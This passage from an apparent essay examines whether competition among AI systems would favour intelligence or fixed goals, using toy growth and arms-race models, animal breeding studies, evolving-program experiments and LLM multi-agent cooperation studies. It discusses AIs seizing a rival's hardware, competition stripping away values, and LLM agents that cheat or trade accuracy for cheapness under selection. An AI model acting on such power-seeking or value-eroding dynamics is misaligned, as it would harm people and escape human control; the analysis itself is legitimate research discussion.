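The maximiser could also postpone most of the work of interpreting its goal. While it is competing, it makes the same decisions as any other AI that is trying to grow, so it rarely needs to know exactly what a paperclip is. It could store some paperclips and a description of how people used them, and return to the problem when it was ready to start production. By then, new physics might have given its goal several possible meanings, as relativity did for the AI that wanted its lamps to flash together. The maximiser would still have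 to choose one, but it could do so after the competition was over.

An example from Arbital makes the disadvantage of a fixed goal seem small. An alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. They would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, even though they don't love paperclips. But their task would be easier than a paperclip maximiser's in one way. If they invented a strange object that might or might not be a paperclip, they could ask whether the alien would pay for it, while the maximiser would have nobody to ask.

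A fixed goal might even save effort. *Orthogonality is expensive* notes that an agent with a specific goal doesn't have to learn about parts of its environment that are irrelevant to that goal, and can get better at handling the patterns that recur in its work. According to the paper, full generality would take too many resources to be practical. In open competition the savings would be limited, because the maximiser would have to understand anything a rival might use against it. But it could ignore whatever was neither useful nor dangerous, while an AI that wanted to understand everything could not. If that saved the maximiser more effort than translation took, the fixed goal would be an advantage overall.

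An AI that wants intelligence would also have to work out what its goal means, because "intelligence" is a human idea too. It would have to decide whether it wants one extremely intelligent mind or a trillion fairly intelligent ones, and how to weigh speed against depth and skill at many kinds of problem against brilliance at one. Mathematics has endless branches, and a mind could keep improving at any one of them without getting better at the rest. A new theory of computation might undermine the AI's idea of intelligence, much as new physics might undermine an idea of bent wire.

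Intelligence may be harder to define than "paperclip". Bostrom defines it as skill in choosing means to ends, but doesn't specify which ends. An AI with some other goal can measure its intelligence by how well it achieves that goal, but an AI whose only goal is intelligence has to choose which problems to test itself on. If it chooses badly, it could spend its resources getting better at tests that don't matter for anything else.

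This AI would also face the other disadvantages of keeping a goal. It could discover that its love of intelligence was an accident of training, or a habit that selection had happened to favour, and would then have to decide whether to keep it. It would also have to turn down changes that would help it grow but undermine what it valued. In its passage on translation costs, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says that the paperclip maximiser may lose to "power-seekers". These pursue power rather than intelligence, and an AI that had to keep working out what counted as intelligence might lose to them as well.

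The essay's side has one reasonable reply, which is that competition would help an AI correct a bad definition of intelligence. An AI that worked hard at useless puzzles would fall behind and could learn from its mistake, whereas a paperclip maximiser would get no such feedback if it had misunderstood paperclips. The intelligence-seeker might therefore find its goal easier to maintain. But it would learn from competition only which abilities helped it win. If it kept revising its definition until "intelligence" meant those abilities, it would be well on the way to becoming a locust, because it would have little reason left to refuse a change that made it grow faster but think less.

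## Does competition reward ever more intelligence, or only enough?

AIs that would grow faster by thinking less may not be rare. In the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, one reader argued that Land's admirers tend to overlook that all thinking uses up negentropy, which is roughly energy in a form that can still do work. A system that models the world in more detail than it needs, or spends longer on a decision than it warrants, has less energy left for growth. Selection therefore removes intelligence whose benefits don't make up for the energy it uses, and "something relatively dumb can outcompete something relatively smart". This is the bounded-rationality objection, named after the idea that real agents have to reason with limited time, memory and energy.

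The commenter accepts that life on Earth has shown some trend towards intelligence, because greater intelligence has occasionally unlocked a new supply of energy. But if current physics is right, there may not always be another supply to unlock. Once a civilisation had found them all, the best competitor might be the simplest machine that could copy itself across space and consume what it found there, much like a dim-witted locust. The commenter calls this an absorbing state, one the world could enter but never leave. Land's admirers would then have to back away from their view or accept that a universe full of these machines was a good outcome.

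One reader replied that intelligence helps gain energy as well as using it, so the objection depends entirely on the word "unnecessary". Humans think more than any other species on Earth and have also taken control of most of the energy within their reach, which the reader thought put the burden of proof on the objector. This is a fair point about the past, but humans became powerful on a planet with plenty of unused coal, oil and farmland, and the objector had already conceded that intelligence is an advantage while there are new energy supplies to exploit.

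The essay's author instead argued that longer thought and a more detailed picture of the world count as intelligence only if they bring a system closer to its goal. On this view, a system should want the ability to think hard when necessary, without the habit of doing it constantly. This is sensible, and it fits Bostrom's definition of intelligence. But it is hard to reconcile with the essay's main claim, because a system that thinks only as hard as its goal requires is treating intelligence as a means to that goal.

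A third reply was that winning groups would combine simple members with clever ones. In a war in space, an army with more self-copying probes could still lose if its strategy was bad, so a group has a reason to include some very intelligent members, though most could remain simple.

### Ants

Another commenter on the essay defended simple competitors with the example of ants, which are enormously successful because biological evolution has slowly tuned them to their surroundings. Small AI agents could reproduce quickly using almost no resources, and could copy useful mechanisms from competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. The commenter thought such a world might favour huge numbers of unsophisticated, fast-mutating agents, which would beat very smart ones by being "fast, numerous, and varied".

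The reply in the thread was that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is probably true of any one species of ant in any one place. It is less reassuring about the agents the commenter imagined, because ants would lose because they adapt slowly, and those agents adapt fast.

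Ants also raise the question of why large brains took so long to evolve. In the post "Stupid Monsters", Land takes their long absence as a sign that genes can hardly keep a powerful mind enslaved, so evolution rarely produced one. A critic in the same thread suggested instead that organs tend to stay as small as they can, especially those that use a lot of energy, and that extra brain may have brought diminishing returns until our ancestors crossed some threshold. One such threshold could be living in groups, which lets an animal learn what others already know instead of having to discover everything for itself.

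### How much intelligence pays

A small model makes the duller explanation more exact. Let *x* be the amount of intelligence a system has, measured by what it costs to run, and let *R* be the size of the prize that intelligence helps it to win. Its net gain is

*R* ln(1 + *x*) − *x*

The logarithm represents diminishing returns, because each further unit of intelligence adds less to the winnings than the one before, while the cost rises steadily. The gain is greatest where one more unit earns exactly what it costs:

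*R*/(1 + *x*) = 1, so *x* = *R* − 1

A prize of 10 therefore justifies an intelligence of 9, and a prize of 5 an intelligence of 4. If the prize is 1 or less, no amount of thinking is worthwhile.

| Intelligence (*x*) | Net gain when *R* = 10 | Net gain when *R* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10.4 | −4.8 |
| 36 | 0.1 | −17.9 |

An AI that loved intelligence and went on to 20 when the prize was 10 would gain 10.4, and would fall behind a paperclip maximiser that stopped at 9. It could avoid this by also stopping at 9 and putting off what it wanted until the competition was over, as the patient paperclip maximiser does. When only a certain amount of intelligence helps an AI compete, wanting more can tempt it to use too many resources, just as wanting paperclips can.

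The model can represent the reply about new resources by letting the prize grow with intelligence. For example, the prize might be 10 until a system reaches an intelligence of 15, then rise to 20 because the system discovers a new source of energy. A system with an intelligence of 9 has a net gain of 14.0. As its intelligence increases, its net gain falls to 12.7 just below the threshold, then jumps to 40.5 at the threshold. Net gain is now highest at an intelligence of 19.

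Natural selection working in small steps would leave a population stuck at 9, because every slightly cleverer variant does slightly worse. That could keep brains small for hundreds of millions of years even if minds never rebelled against genes. An AI that designs its successors might foresee the new source of energy and go straight from 9 to 19. Planning therefore makes AI systems less likely than animals to get stuck at a low level of intelligence. The planner's goals don't matter here, since a paperclip maximiser would make the same jump.

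### Out-thinking a rival

In the model so far, a system exploits something that doesn't adapt to it, such as sunlight. The owner of a solar farm gains little from predicting the sun's movements to the millionth of a second. But a rival can respond by becoming more intelligent, so the intelligence that was enough last year may not be enough now. Biologists call this a Red Queen race, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs as fast as she can to stay in the same place. When foxes get faster, only the faster rabbits survive, and the slower foxes then go hungry.

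The effect on spending can be large. Imagine two AIs that fight over a prize worth 100, where each wins a share of the prize equal to its share of their combined spending on intelligence. An AI that spends *x* against a rival that spends *y* ends up with

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

An AI that spends *x* against a rival's *y* does best when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. When both AIs choose this way, each spends 25, receives half of the prize of 100, and keeps 25. If each had spent only 1, each would have kept 49, but either could then have gained by spending more. With ten AIs competing, each spends 9, so together they use up 90 of the 100.

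Spending rises further if staying ahead matters most. An AI that expects to be destroyed if it falls behind its only rival should care about the difference between them rather than how much it keeps. Two AIs that reason this way will each spend 50 and keep nothing. The size of the prize still limits what they spend, so even an arms race doesn't reward unlimited intelligence.

Arms races give Land's side some support that the solar farm doesn't. Suppose one of the two AIs enjoys intelligence for its own sake, so that a tenth of what it spends on intelligence comes back to it as enjoyment. If both AIs settle on their best replies to each other, the enthusiast spends 27.7 and its rival 24.9. After subtracting that spending, the enthusiast has 24.9 left and the rival has 22.4. The enthusiast's taste for intelligence works like a public commitment to fight hard, which leads the rival to spend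 a little less.

But the enthusiast has slightly less than the 25 it would have kept if it didn't love intelligence. If these are the only two AIs in the world, it is still winning. If there are thousands of such pairs, the AIs in pairs where neither loves intelligence will keep 25 each and grow slightly faster than the enthusiast. And a paperclip maximiser with only one rival could work out that it should spend more, even if it didn't love intelligence.

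### Guppies with larger brains

Biologists have bred animals for larger brains and measured what they gained and lost. The best-known experiments use guppies, small fish that reproduce quickly. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the breeding method. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers first let each pair produce at least two clutches. They then weighed the parents' brains and compared the weights with those expected for fish of that length. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. From each group, they made one line from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest relative brain size and another from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest. In later generations, they bred from the top 30 and the bottom 30 pairs.

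By the fifth generation, the large-brained fish had brains 15.4 per cent larger for their body size and 11.9 per cent more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

The larger brains brought some benefits. Females from the large-brained lines did better in a learning task that involved numbers. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, disputed whether this showed that larger brains lead to better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues put males in a maze with a female to find, and the large-brained males learned the route faster. But in a test of 96 females in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict the strategies the fish used to learn.

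The large-brained lines also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. These differences appeared after only a few generations of laboratory breeding, and the smaller guts suggest that the brain had taken energy or material from other organs. This supports the more mundane explanation of why brains stayed small for so long. Land's explanation could still be true, but it isn't needed for fish.

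The effect of a larger brain on a guppy's lifespan depended on whether predators were present. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that in streams with predators, large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer than small-brained ones, while males showed no difference. The contrast between the sexes is less certain than the title suggests, because the direct test for it gave a *P* value of 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies in safe conditions and found that large-brained fish of both sexes lived 22 per cent shorter lives.

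Combining the two results for females gives a rough estimate of when a larger brain lengthens life. If it multiplies the risk of death from ageing by 1/0.78 ≈ 1.28 and the risk from predators by 1/1.135 ≈ 0.88, it lengthens life only when predators would otherwise cause more than about 70 per cent of deaths. This figure could easily be wrong, because the risk of death from ageing changes over a life and the calculation ignores the smaller number of offspring. Still, whether a larger brain helps or harms its owner depends on the surroundings.

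The 22 per cent figure cannot apply to AI, because a guppy has to grow its brain from its own food and carry it around, while an AI can rent a large computer for an hour. But the usefulness of intelligence might depend on danger for AIs too. AIs with no enemies and a steady supply of energy would have less use for intelligence than AIs under attack, so peace could favour simpler systems.

### Flies, wasps and pheasants

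Brain size is only an indirect measure of intelligence, but other researchers have bred insects for learning itself. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that as fruit flies in several separate populations evolved better learning, their larvae became worse at competing for food. In at least one set of populations, the improved learning carried over to a task that the researchers had not used for breeding, with different stimuli and a different punishment, so the flies had become better at learning in a fairly general sense.

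Flies bred for learning had shorter lives, and the trade-off also runs in the opposite direction. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that long-lived flies were almost 40 per cent worse at learning an association with a smell when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies which adapted to poor food over generations also became worse learners. In both cases, learning declined while selection improved something else. The intelligence of AI systems might decline in the same way if buyers cared mostly about price.

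Learning doesn't always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn associations quickly. They lived as long as ordinary wasps, carried as much fat, grew as large and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning fell back towards the ordinary level once the researchers stopped selecting for it, and fell more slowly when they only relaxed the selection.

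Evidence from the wild is harder to interpret because nobody controls which animals learn well. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants survived longer if they had been slow, in earlier tests, to unlearn an association that was no longer true. The paper also describes male worms bred to learn smells better, which were less active and died sooner but fathered more offspring.

In all the breeding experiments, a gene that improves learning may also have an unrelated harmful effect, so the harm may not come from learning itself. For example, the link between learning and weak larvae might be an accident of how flies develop. Engineers can often separate features that biology ties together, so some of these drawbacks might not apply to AI. The need for energy would still apply, because all computation uses it.

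### When learning beats an inborn response

Even free learning would not always be worth having, because an animal that learns makes mistakes which an animal born with the right response avoids. Consider a fly that has to choose between two fruits, one good and one bitter. Let the orange be the good one in a fraction *f* of generations. A fly with an inborn preference for oranges is then right with probability *f*. A fly that learns from one taste is right with probability *r*, which measures how reliable its experience is, and it pays a cost *c* for the ability. Learning wins when

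*r* − *c* > *f*

If oranges are good in 80 per cent of generations, tasting one is a reliable guide 90 per cent of the time and the effort of learning takes off 5 points, learning beats an inborn preference by 85 to 80. If tasting is right only 70 per cent of the time, the inborn preference wins easily. Learning is most useful when the world changes between generations, which makes *f* low, but stays the same within one lifetime, which keeps *r* high. If the world changes from minute to minute, the morning's experience is no guide to the afternoon, and learning loses its value.

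According to *Origins of Knowledge*, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell for dozens of generations of fruit flies, and found that the reliability of these associations over the flies' evolutionary history shaped what the flies could learn. Similarly, rats easily connect a taste with a later stomach illness, or a sight and sound with an electric shock, but have more trouble with the opposite pairings. Selection has given them specialised learning abilities, each suited to a connection that mattered to their ancestors.

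*Orthogonality is expensive* attributes this kind of trade-off between general and specialised ability to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. The theorems are weaker evidence than they sound, because AI systems will never face every possible problem. The real world is very regular, and a learner that exploits this regularity can be good at a wide range of the tasks that actually occur.

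The line between learned and inborn responses is blurred for AI systems, which could help the simple ones. A fly's inborn preferences can change only when flies breed, but a company or a more intelligent AI can send new rules to a million simple agents overnight. The agents' "inborn" responses would then keep up with a world that changed every day, even though none of the agents could learn. This arrangement still needs a good learner to work out the new rules, but one may be enough.

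### Programs that evolve

Simplicity can spread under competition, as it did in Tierra, a small computer world that the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Programs in Tierra copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions, and errors soon produced parasites of about 45, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Because the parasites were shorter, they could copy themselves faster.

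Like the agents in the argument about ants, the parasites prospered by using a mechanism that another program supplied. Those agents would also share the parasites' weakness, which was that they could not reproduce when hosts became scarce. The simplest programs could therefore never take over the whole of Tierra. But this result is weaker evidence about intelligence than about copying, because Tierra had nothing like a new energy source that only a clever program could unlock. In the terms of the earlier model, the prize for intelligence was close to zero.

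In Avida, a later system built on the same idea, researchers found that the rate of copying errors can reverse the outcome of a competition. Some programs copy themselves quickly, but almost any error ruins their offspring. Others copy more slowly but tolerate errors well. Caltech reports that the fast programs win when errors are rare and can lose when errors are common, which the researchers call "survival of the flattest". They expected a colony of asexual bacteria under the same stresses to behave much the same way.

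Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the fast type makes ten copies in the time the slow type makes eight, and a fraction *m* of each type's copies contain errors. These errors kill every faulty copy of the fast type but only one in ten faulty copies of the slow type. The fast type then has 10(1 − *m*) surviving copies and the slow type has 8(1 − 0.1*m*), so the slow type has more survivors once errors affect more than about 22 per cent of copies.

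A highly intelligent system might be fragile in this way if its abilities depended on many parts working together, while a simple one might survive almost any change. But a computer can copy a file perfectly and check the copy, so errors in ordinary copying would hardly ever reach 22 per cent. The danger is more realistic when an AI redesigns itself, because each redesign is a large change and some will fail. Even then, the AI could test a new version before replacing the old one, which neither bacteria nor the programs in Avida can do.

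### Sharing the cost of a mind

Copying also changes the economics. Every large-brained guppy has to grow its own brain, but once someone has designed an intelligent AI, a million copies can use the design. The earlier model can include this. Let *N* copies share a design that costs *x* to develop, and let each copy pay a running cost of *k* for every unit of intelligence. The net gain of the whole group is

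*NR* ln(1 + *x*) − *x* − *Nkx*

and the best level of intelligence is

*x* = *NR*/(1 + *Nk*) − 1

With a prize *R* of 10 and a running cost *k* of 0.1, the best level of intelligence is about 8 for a single system and 98 for a group of a thousand copies. As the group grows further, each copy's share of the design cost becomes negligible, but the running cost still keeps the best level from exceeding *R*/*k* − 1, which here is 99.

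AIs could lower that cost too. Berglas expects them to design better components, and if these halved the cost to 0.05, the limit would rise from 99 to 199. This is the best case for thinking that competition rewards ever more intelligence, because each gain would reduce the cost of the next. But this would continue only while costs kept falling or prizes kept growing. Both will stop somewhere if physics sets a minimum cost for computation and the supply of energy is finite, which is the bounded-rationality objection. Intelligence might be far above any human mind's by then, so the objection doesn't show that the winners would be simple. They would be simple only if the prizes still available were small compared with the cost of thinking about them.

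An AI that wanted intelligence for its own sake might go far past the limit and lose little. In a very large group with a limit of 99, each copy has a net gain of 36.2. If the group went on to 150, that would fall to 35.2. If a rival that stopped at 99 grew by 10 per cent a period, the AI that went on to 150 would grow by about 9.7 per cent. If they started at equal sizes, the slower one's share of the total would take about 1,900 periods to fall to 1 per cent. A paperclip maximiser that made a few paperclips along the way could lose ground at the same rate.

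## Would competition leave one kind of AI or many?

In the growth models so far, all AIs compete for a single supply of resources, and even a tiny handicap can eventually leave one type of AI with almost nothing. Species rarely compete so completely. Hawks and owls both eat mice, but hawks hunt by day and most owls by night, and neither has driven the other out. If AI systems divided up the world in a similar way, an AI whose final goal made it less efficient might last indefinitely beside more efficient competitors.

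### Competitive exclusion

When two species use the same limited resources in the same way, and conditions stay constant, the better competitor eventually eliminates the other. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Species can avoid it by occupying different niches, and a model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s shows how different the niches have to be.

Imagine two types of AI, with invented numbers. Growers spend their whole income on running copies of themselves, and the available resources would support 120 of them. Clippers are impatient paperclip maximisers that spend a sixth of their income on paperclips, so the same resources would support only 100 clippers. If there are *G* growers and *C* clippers, their numbers change at the rates

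d*G*/d*t* = *r*₁*G* × (1 − (*G* + *aC*)/120)

d*C*/d*t* = *r*₂*C* × (1 − (*C* + *aG*)/100)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which each type grows when resources are plentiful. The overlap, *a*, is how strongly members of different types compete, relative to members of the same type. At an overlap of 0 the two types don't compete, and at 1 a grower competes with a clipper as much as another clipper would.

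Suppose a single clipper arrives where 120 growers already live. If the overlap is 0.5, the growers take up 60 of the 100 places that clippers could fill, so the clipper has room to multiply. The populations settle at about 93 growers and 53 clippers. If the overlap is 0.9, the growers take up the equivalent of 108 places, more than the 100 available to clippers, and the clippers die out.

| Overlap | Growers in the end | Clippers in the end |
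|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 111 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 0 |

The growth rates affect how quickly this happens, but not which types survive. If a goal reduces the number of copies that the resources can support by a fraction *h*, the AIs that hold it survive as long as

*a* < 1 − *h*

For clippers, *h* is a sixth, so the overlap has to be below about 0.83 for them to survive. A goal that took up only a thousandth of its holders' resources would survive at any overlap below 0.999. This weakens the selection argument, which relies on small disadvantages adding up over a long time. For example, having to keep the idea of a paperclip up to date would eliminate the paperclip maximisers only if they and their rivals used almost exactly the same resources.

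### What AI systems would compete for

Two kinds of AI that need the same chips and electricity can both survive if they have different customers. Suppose one drafts contracts and the other designs drugs. If lawyers pay more than drug companies, the contract AI can outbid the drug AI for chips. But it won't necessarily buy all of them, because each additional contract is worth less than the one before, and eventually another chip would earn more by designing drugs.

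Niches may protect AIs less well than they protect animals, though. A general-purpose AI might switch from contract work to drug research in an afternoon, whereas a finch can't grow a new beak to eat a rival's seeds. If one AI could do every job more cheaply than the specialists, their niches wouldn't protect them.

A variety of jobs also doesn't guarantee a variety of goals. Suppose growers and clippers can both draft contracts and design drugs. They then compete for both kinds of work, and growers win. The world ends up with AIs that draft contracts and AIs that design drugs, all with the same final goal. For several goals to last, each must come with an advantage in some niche. An AI that wanted intelligence for its own sake might have such a niche, because it might do pure mathematics for less than any other AI would accept.

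### Plankton and the cost of being common

The AI researcher Beren Millidge used plankton as an example in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. The ocean contains a huge variety of plankton, even though they compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere. Ecologists call this the paradox of the plankton, because one might expect a single species to have killed off all the others. One old explanation is that conditions change before any species can eliminate its competitors. New chips and algorithms might keep interrupting the competition among AIs in the same way.

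Millidge offers several other reasons why no super-organism takes over. Energy an organism spends on one ability is not available for another, so specialists can beat a generalist at particular things. A species also creates niches for others by being there, as trees do for woodpeckers. When one species becomes very common, its competitors gain more by evolving ways to counter it. This last effect is called frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is.

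For example, suppose hackers study whichever AI system is most widespread. When very rare, system A grows by 10 per cent a year and system B by 7 per cent, but each loses 0.06 percentage points of growth for every 1 per cent of the market it holds. When A has 99 per cent of the market, it grows by 4.1 per cent and B by 6.9 per cent, so B gains ground. Their shares settle at 75 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B, where both grow by 5.5 per cent, so A never eliminates B even though it is the better system.

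Being common can also be an advantage. People write more tools for a popular system, which makes it more useful and attracts more users. If this advantage outweighs the added risk from hackers, whichever system gets ahead early may end up with the whole market, even if it is worse than its rivals.

Neither effect depends on a system's final goal unless others can recognise and respond to that goal. Millidge expects that if someone built a paperclip maximiser in a world full of other AIs, the others would have strong reasons to band together and stop it. They could react the same way to an AI that wanted only to become more intelligent, since it would want their hardware too.

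### Trading components or keeping them

Berglas doubts that AIs would stay as separate as species do. He illustrates this in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* with a story about three AIs called Alice, Bob and Carol. Bob develops a better logic component and shares it with the others, and they share their own new components for learning and planning. With each exchange the three become more alike, until they are essentially one AI running on five computers.

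Alice then develops a component for game theory and keeps it secret to dominate Bob and Carol, which respond by keeping their own inventions from Alice. Alice loses, and the winners extract the game theory component for their own use before taking over Alice's hardware. Later, one of the computers becomes isolated for a while and develops separately into a fourth AI, Dave.

Whether AIs merge or diverge depends on how fast they trade components compared with how fast they invent them. Suppose two AIs have 10,000 components each. Every year, new inventions make them differ in 30 more components, and they adopt a common version of 20 per cent of those that differ. The number of differences settles at 150, because 20 per cent of 150 is 30. If they adopt a common version of only 1 per cent a year, the number climbs towards 3,000.

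The bacteria in Berglas's comparison exchange plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can pass even between different species. A plasmid that protects against an antibiotic can spread through several species without making them alike in other ways. Animals of different species mostly can't exchange genes this way.

An AI's final goal can spread along with a useful component only if the AI refuses to share that component, as Alice does. Free trade in components could therefore make AIs more alike in ability while their goals remain varied.

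This holds only if a component doesn't affect the goals of the AI that installs it. Berglas suggests some new components might alter an AI's personality. An AI that wanted to protect its goal would then have to refuse components it couldn't fully inspect, and if many AIs did so, lineages would begin to separate. Distance could separate them too. Alpha Centauri is more than four light years away, so an AI there would wait almost nine years for an answer from Earth. Millidge thinks such distant systems would mostly have to think for themselves and might diverge.

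### The values that competition might remove

The variety of plankton offers little reassurance to people who worry about AI's values. Plankton have no values, as Millidge admits, and many kinds of ruthless AI could be as bad as one.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" is the best-known statement of this worry. As Millidge summarises it, AIs would copy themselves so quickly that they would soon have to compete for what they needed to survive. Any AI that spent resources on something else it valued would lose to those that didn't, until the only AIs left were identical and maximised power and reproduction. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes similar futures, in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent systems but gradually eliminates everything people care about. On both views, intelligence could flourish without serving any worthwhile purpose.

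*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on a very small scale. Twenty agents, all copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Agents that went bankrupt disappeared, and the model wrote prompts for their replacements by varying those of profitable agents. None of the agents knew how the market worked or how well they were doing.

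One market fined agents for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. The other had no penalty for mistakes but charged agents for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Working out right answers took tokens, and prompts with lines such as "Silence is mandatory" took over. This supports the pessimists' claim that competition can destroy something valuable merely because it costs a little, but competition also made accuracy more common when the market rewarded it.

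The experiment also shows that competition can quickly reduce variety. In the market that charged for tokens, an average of only 1.3 of the 20 founding lineages survived, and in eight of ten runs every agent at the end descended from a single founder. When the researchers removed two agents at random each round, an average of 6.7 lineages survived. The two cases had almost the same number of removals, so selection explains most of the difference. The market that fined mistakes kept an average of 5.1 lineages, but it removed far fewer agents, so it is harder to compare. All the agents did the same job, so they had no separate niches in which to survive.

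### Cooperation as a way to win

Millidge's main reply to Alexander is that competition created many of the values Alexander fears it would destroy. People who work together can defeat people who fight alone, so selection favoured feelings that help groups hold together. Affection and friendship make people help one another, anger makes them punish cheats, and each new generation learns to do the same through ideals such as honour and justice. Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop similar values for similar reasons.

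He expects this only under certain conditions:

- The AIs have roughly equal power, so that a group of them can restrain any one that misbehaves. An AI could be stronger than each of the others and still be weaker than all of them together.
- They can gain from dealing with one another. An AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two people with many interests.
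- They meet repeatedly, remember what happened, and learn about one another's reputations.
- They can communicate well.
- They have too little computing power to calculate the best time to cheat, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, shows why repeated meetings matter. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate they get 2 points each, and if both cheat they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single game, cheating earns more whatever the other player does. But suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and the other player will cooperate until you cheat and then cheat for ever. Cooperating throughout earns 2 points in each of an average of five rounds, or 10 in total, while cheating from the start earns 3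 points, then 1 in each of an average of four more rounds, or 7 in total. With these scores, cooperating earns more whenever the chance of another round is above 50 per cent.

Even if AIs learned to cooperate, they might not value cooperation for its own sake. A commenter on the talk contrasted friendship, which people value in itself, with useful habits, which they give up once the habits stop working. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then dropped it when somebody suggested a better one. An AI that cooperates only because cooperation is useful would drop its allies just as easily. Millidge has shown why competition might favour cooperation as an instrumental goal, but not why cooperation would become a final goal, and Land's argument about intelligence has the same gap.

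Competition might favour a real attachment to cooperation if AIs could read one another's minds, because they might prefer partners that would stay loyal even when they could gain from betrayal. Millidge thinks AIs may well be able to monitor one another's thoughts, but he concludes that many human values would disappear because there would be no cheating for them to prevent. AIs might also get the benefits of loyalty through binding contracts, without caring about loyalty.

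Berglas doubts that AIs would need to cooperate much. An AI might find it easier to run its own mind on a neighbour's hardware than to maintain a relationship with that neighbour. Several commenters pointed out that AIs might cooperate only with one another, and one noted that people cooperate a great deal among themselves and still treat other animals badly. Millidge agreed in reply that competition doesn't always produce good values and that the cooperation needn't involve people.

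### Experiments with language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether cooperation could evolve through reputation alone. Each generation had twelve agents, all using the same language model and each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of twelve rounds, half the agents could give some of their resources to a partner, who received double the amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors could see how generous their partners had recently been. The richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

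After ten generations, only groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become more cooperative on average, and only in three of five runs. In those three runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Cooperation may therefore depend on a small difference at the start, though five runs are too few to be sure. Groups using GPT-4o became less generous. Results for groups using Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and cooperation collapsed in some runs that had looked promising.

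Selection may not have caused the improvement. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, generosity would rise even if generous agents had no advantage. The experiment had no comparison group without selection, so it could not rule this out.

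Later experiments used newer models and different games, so none is an exact replication. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player can gain by cheating. They told every model to maximise its own points. They then simulated selection by letting the models that scored well become more common. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

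| Rules of the game | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator can play on the models' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Models can agree on binding payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made cooperation rarer when the players met only once and almost universal when they met repeatedly, which fits Millidge's condition about repeated dealings. Reputation was much less effective. When the models changed partners every round and could see their partners' past behaviour, the average payoff was only 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 with more detailed histories. The researchers did not test reputation under selection. The results also support the commenter's distinction between friendship and useful habits. Most of the models cheated almost every time in single rounds, so they apparently cooperated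 in the other games because it raised their own payoffs.

Large, anonymous groups are a harder test of cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction was doing better. The players knew how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who. In groups of four, average welfare ended up 57 to 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible result to the best, depending on the game. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare ended up 4 to 23 per cent of the way. Millidge's conditions predict something like this, because players can't build reputations or punish cheats when they don't know who cooperated.

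Mistakes can also undermine cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. Simulated populations of twelve then evolved until only one of these attitudes remained. When all three started equally common and no agent made mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

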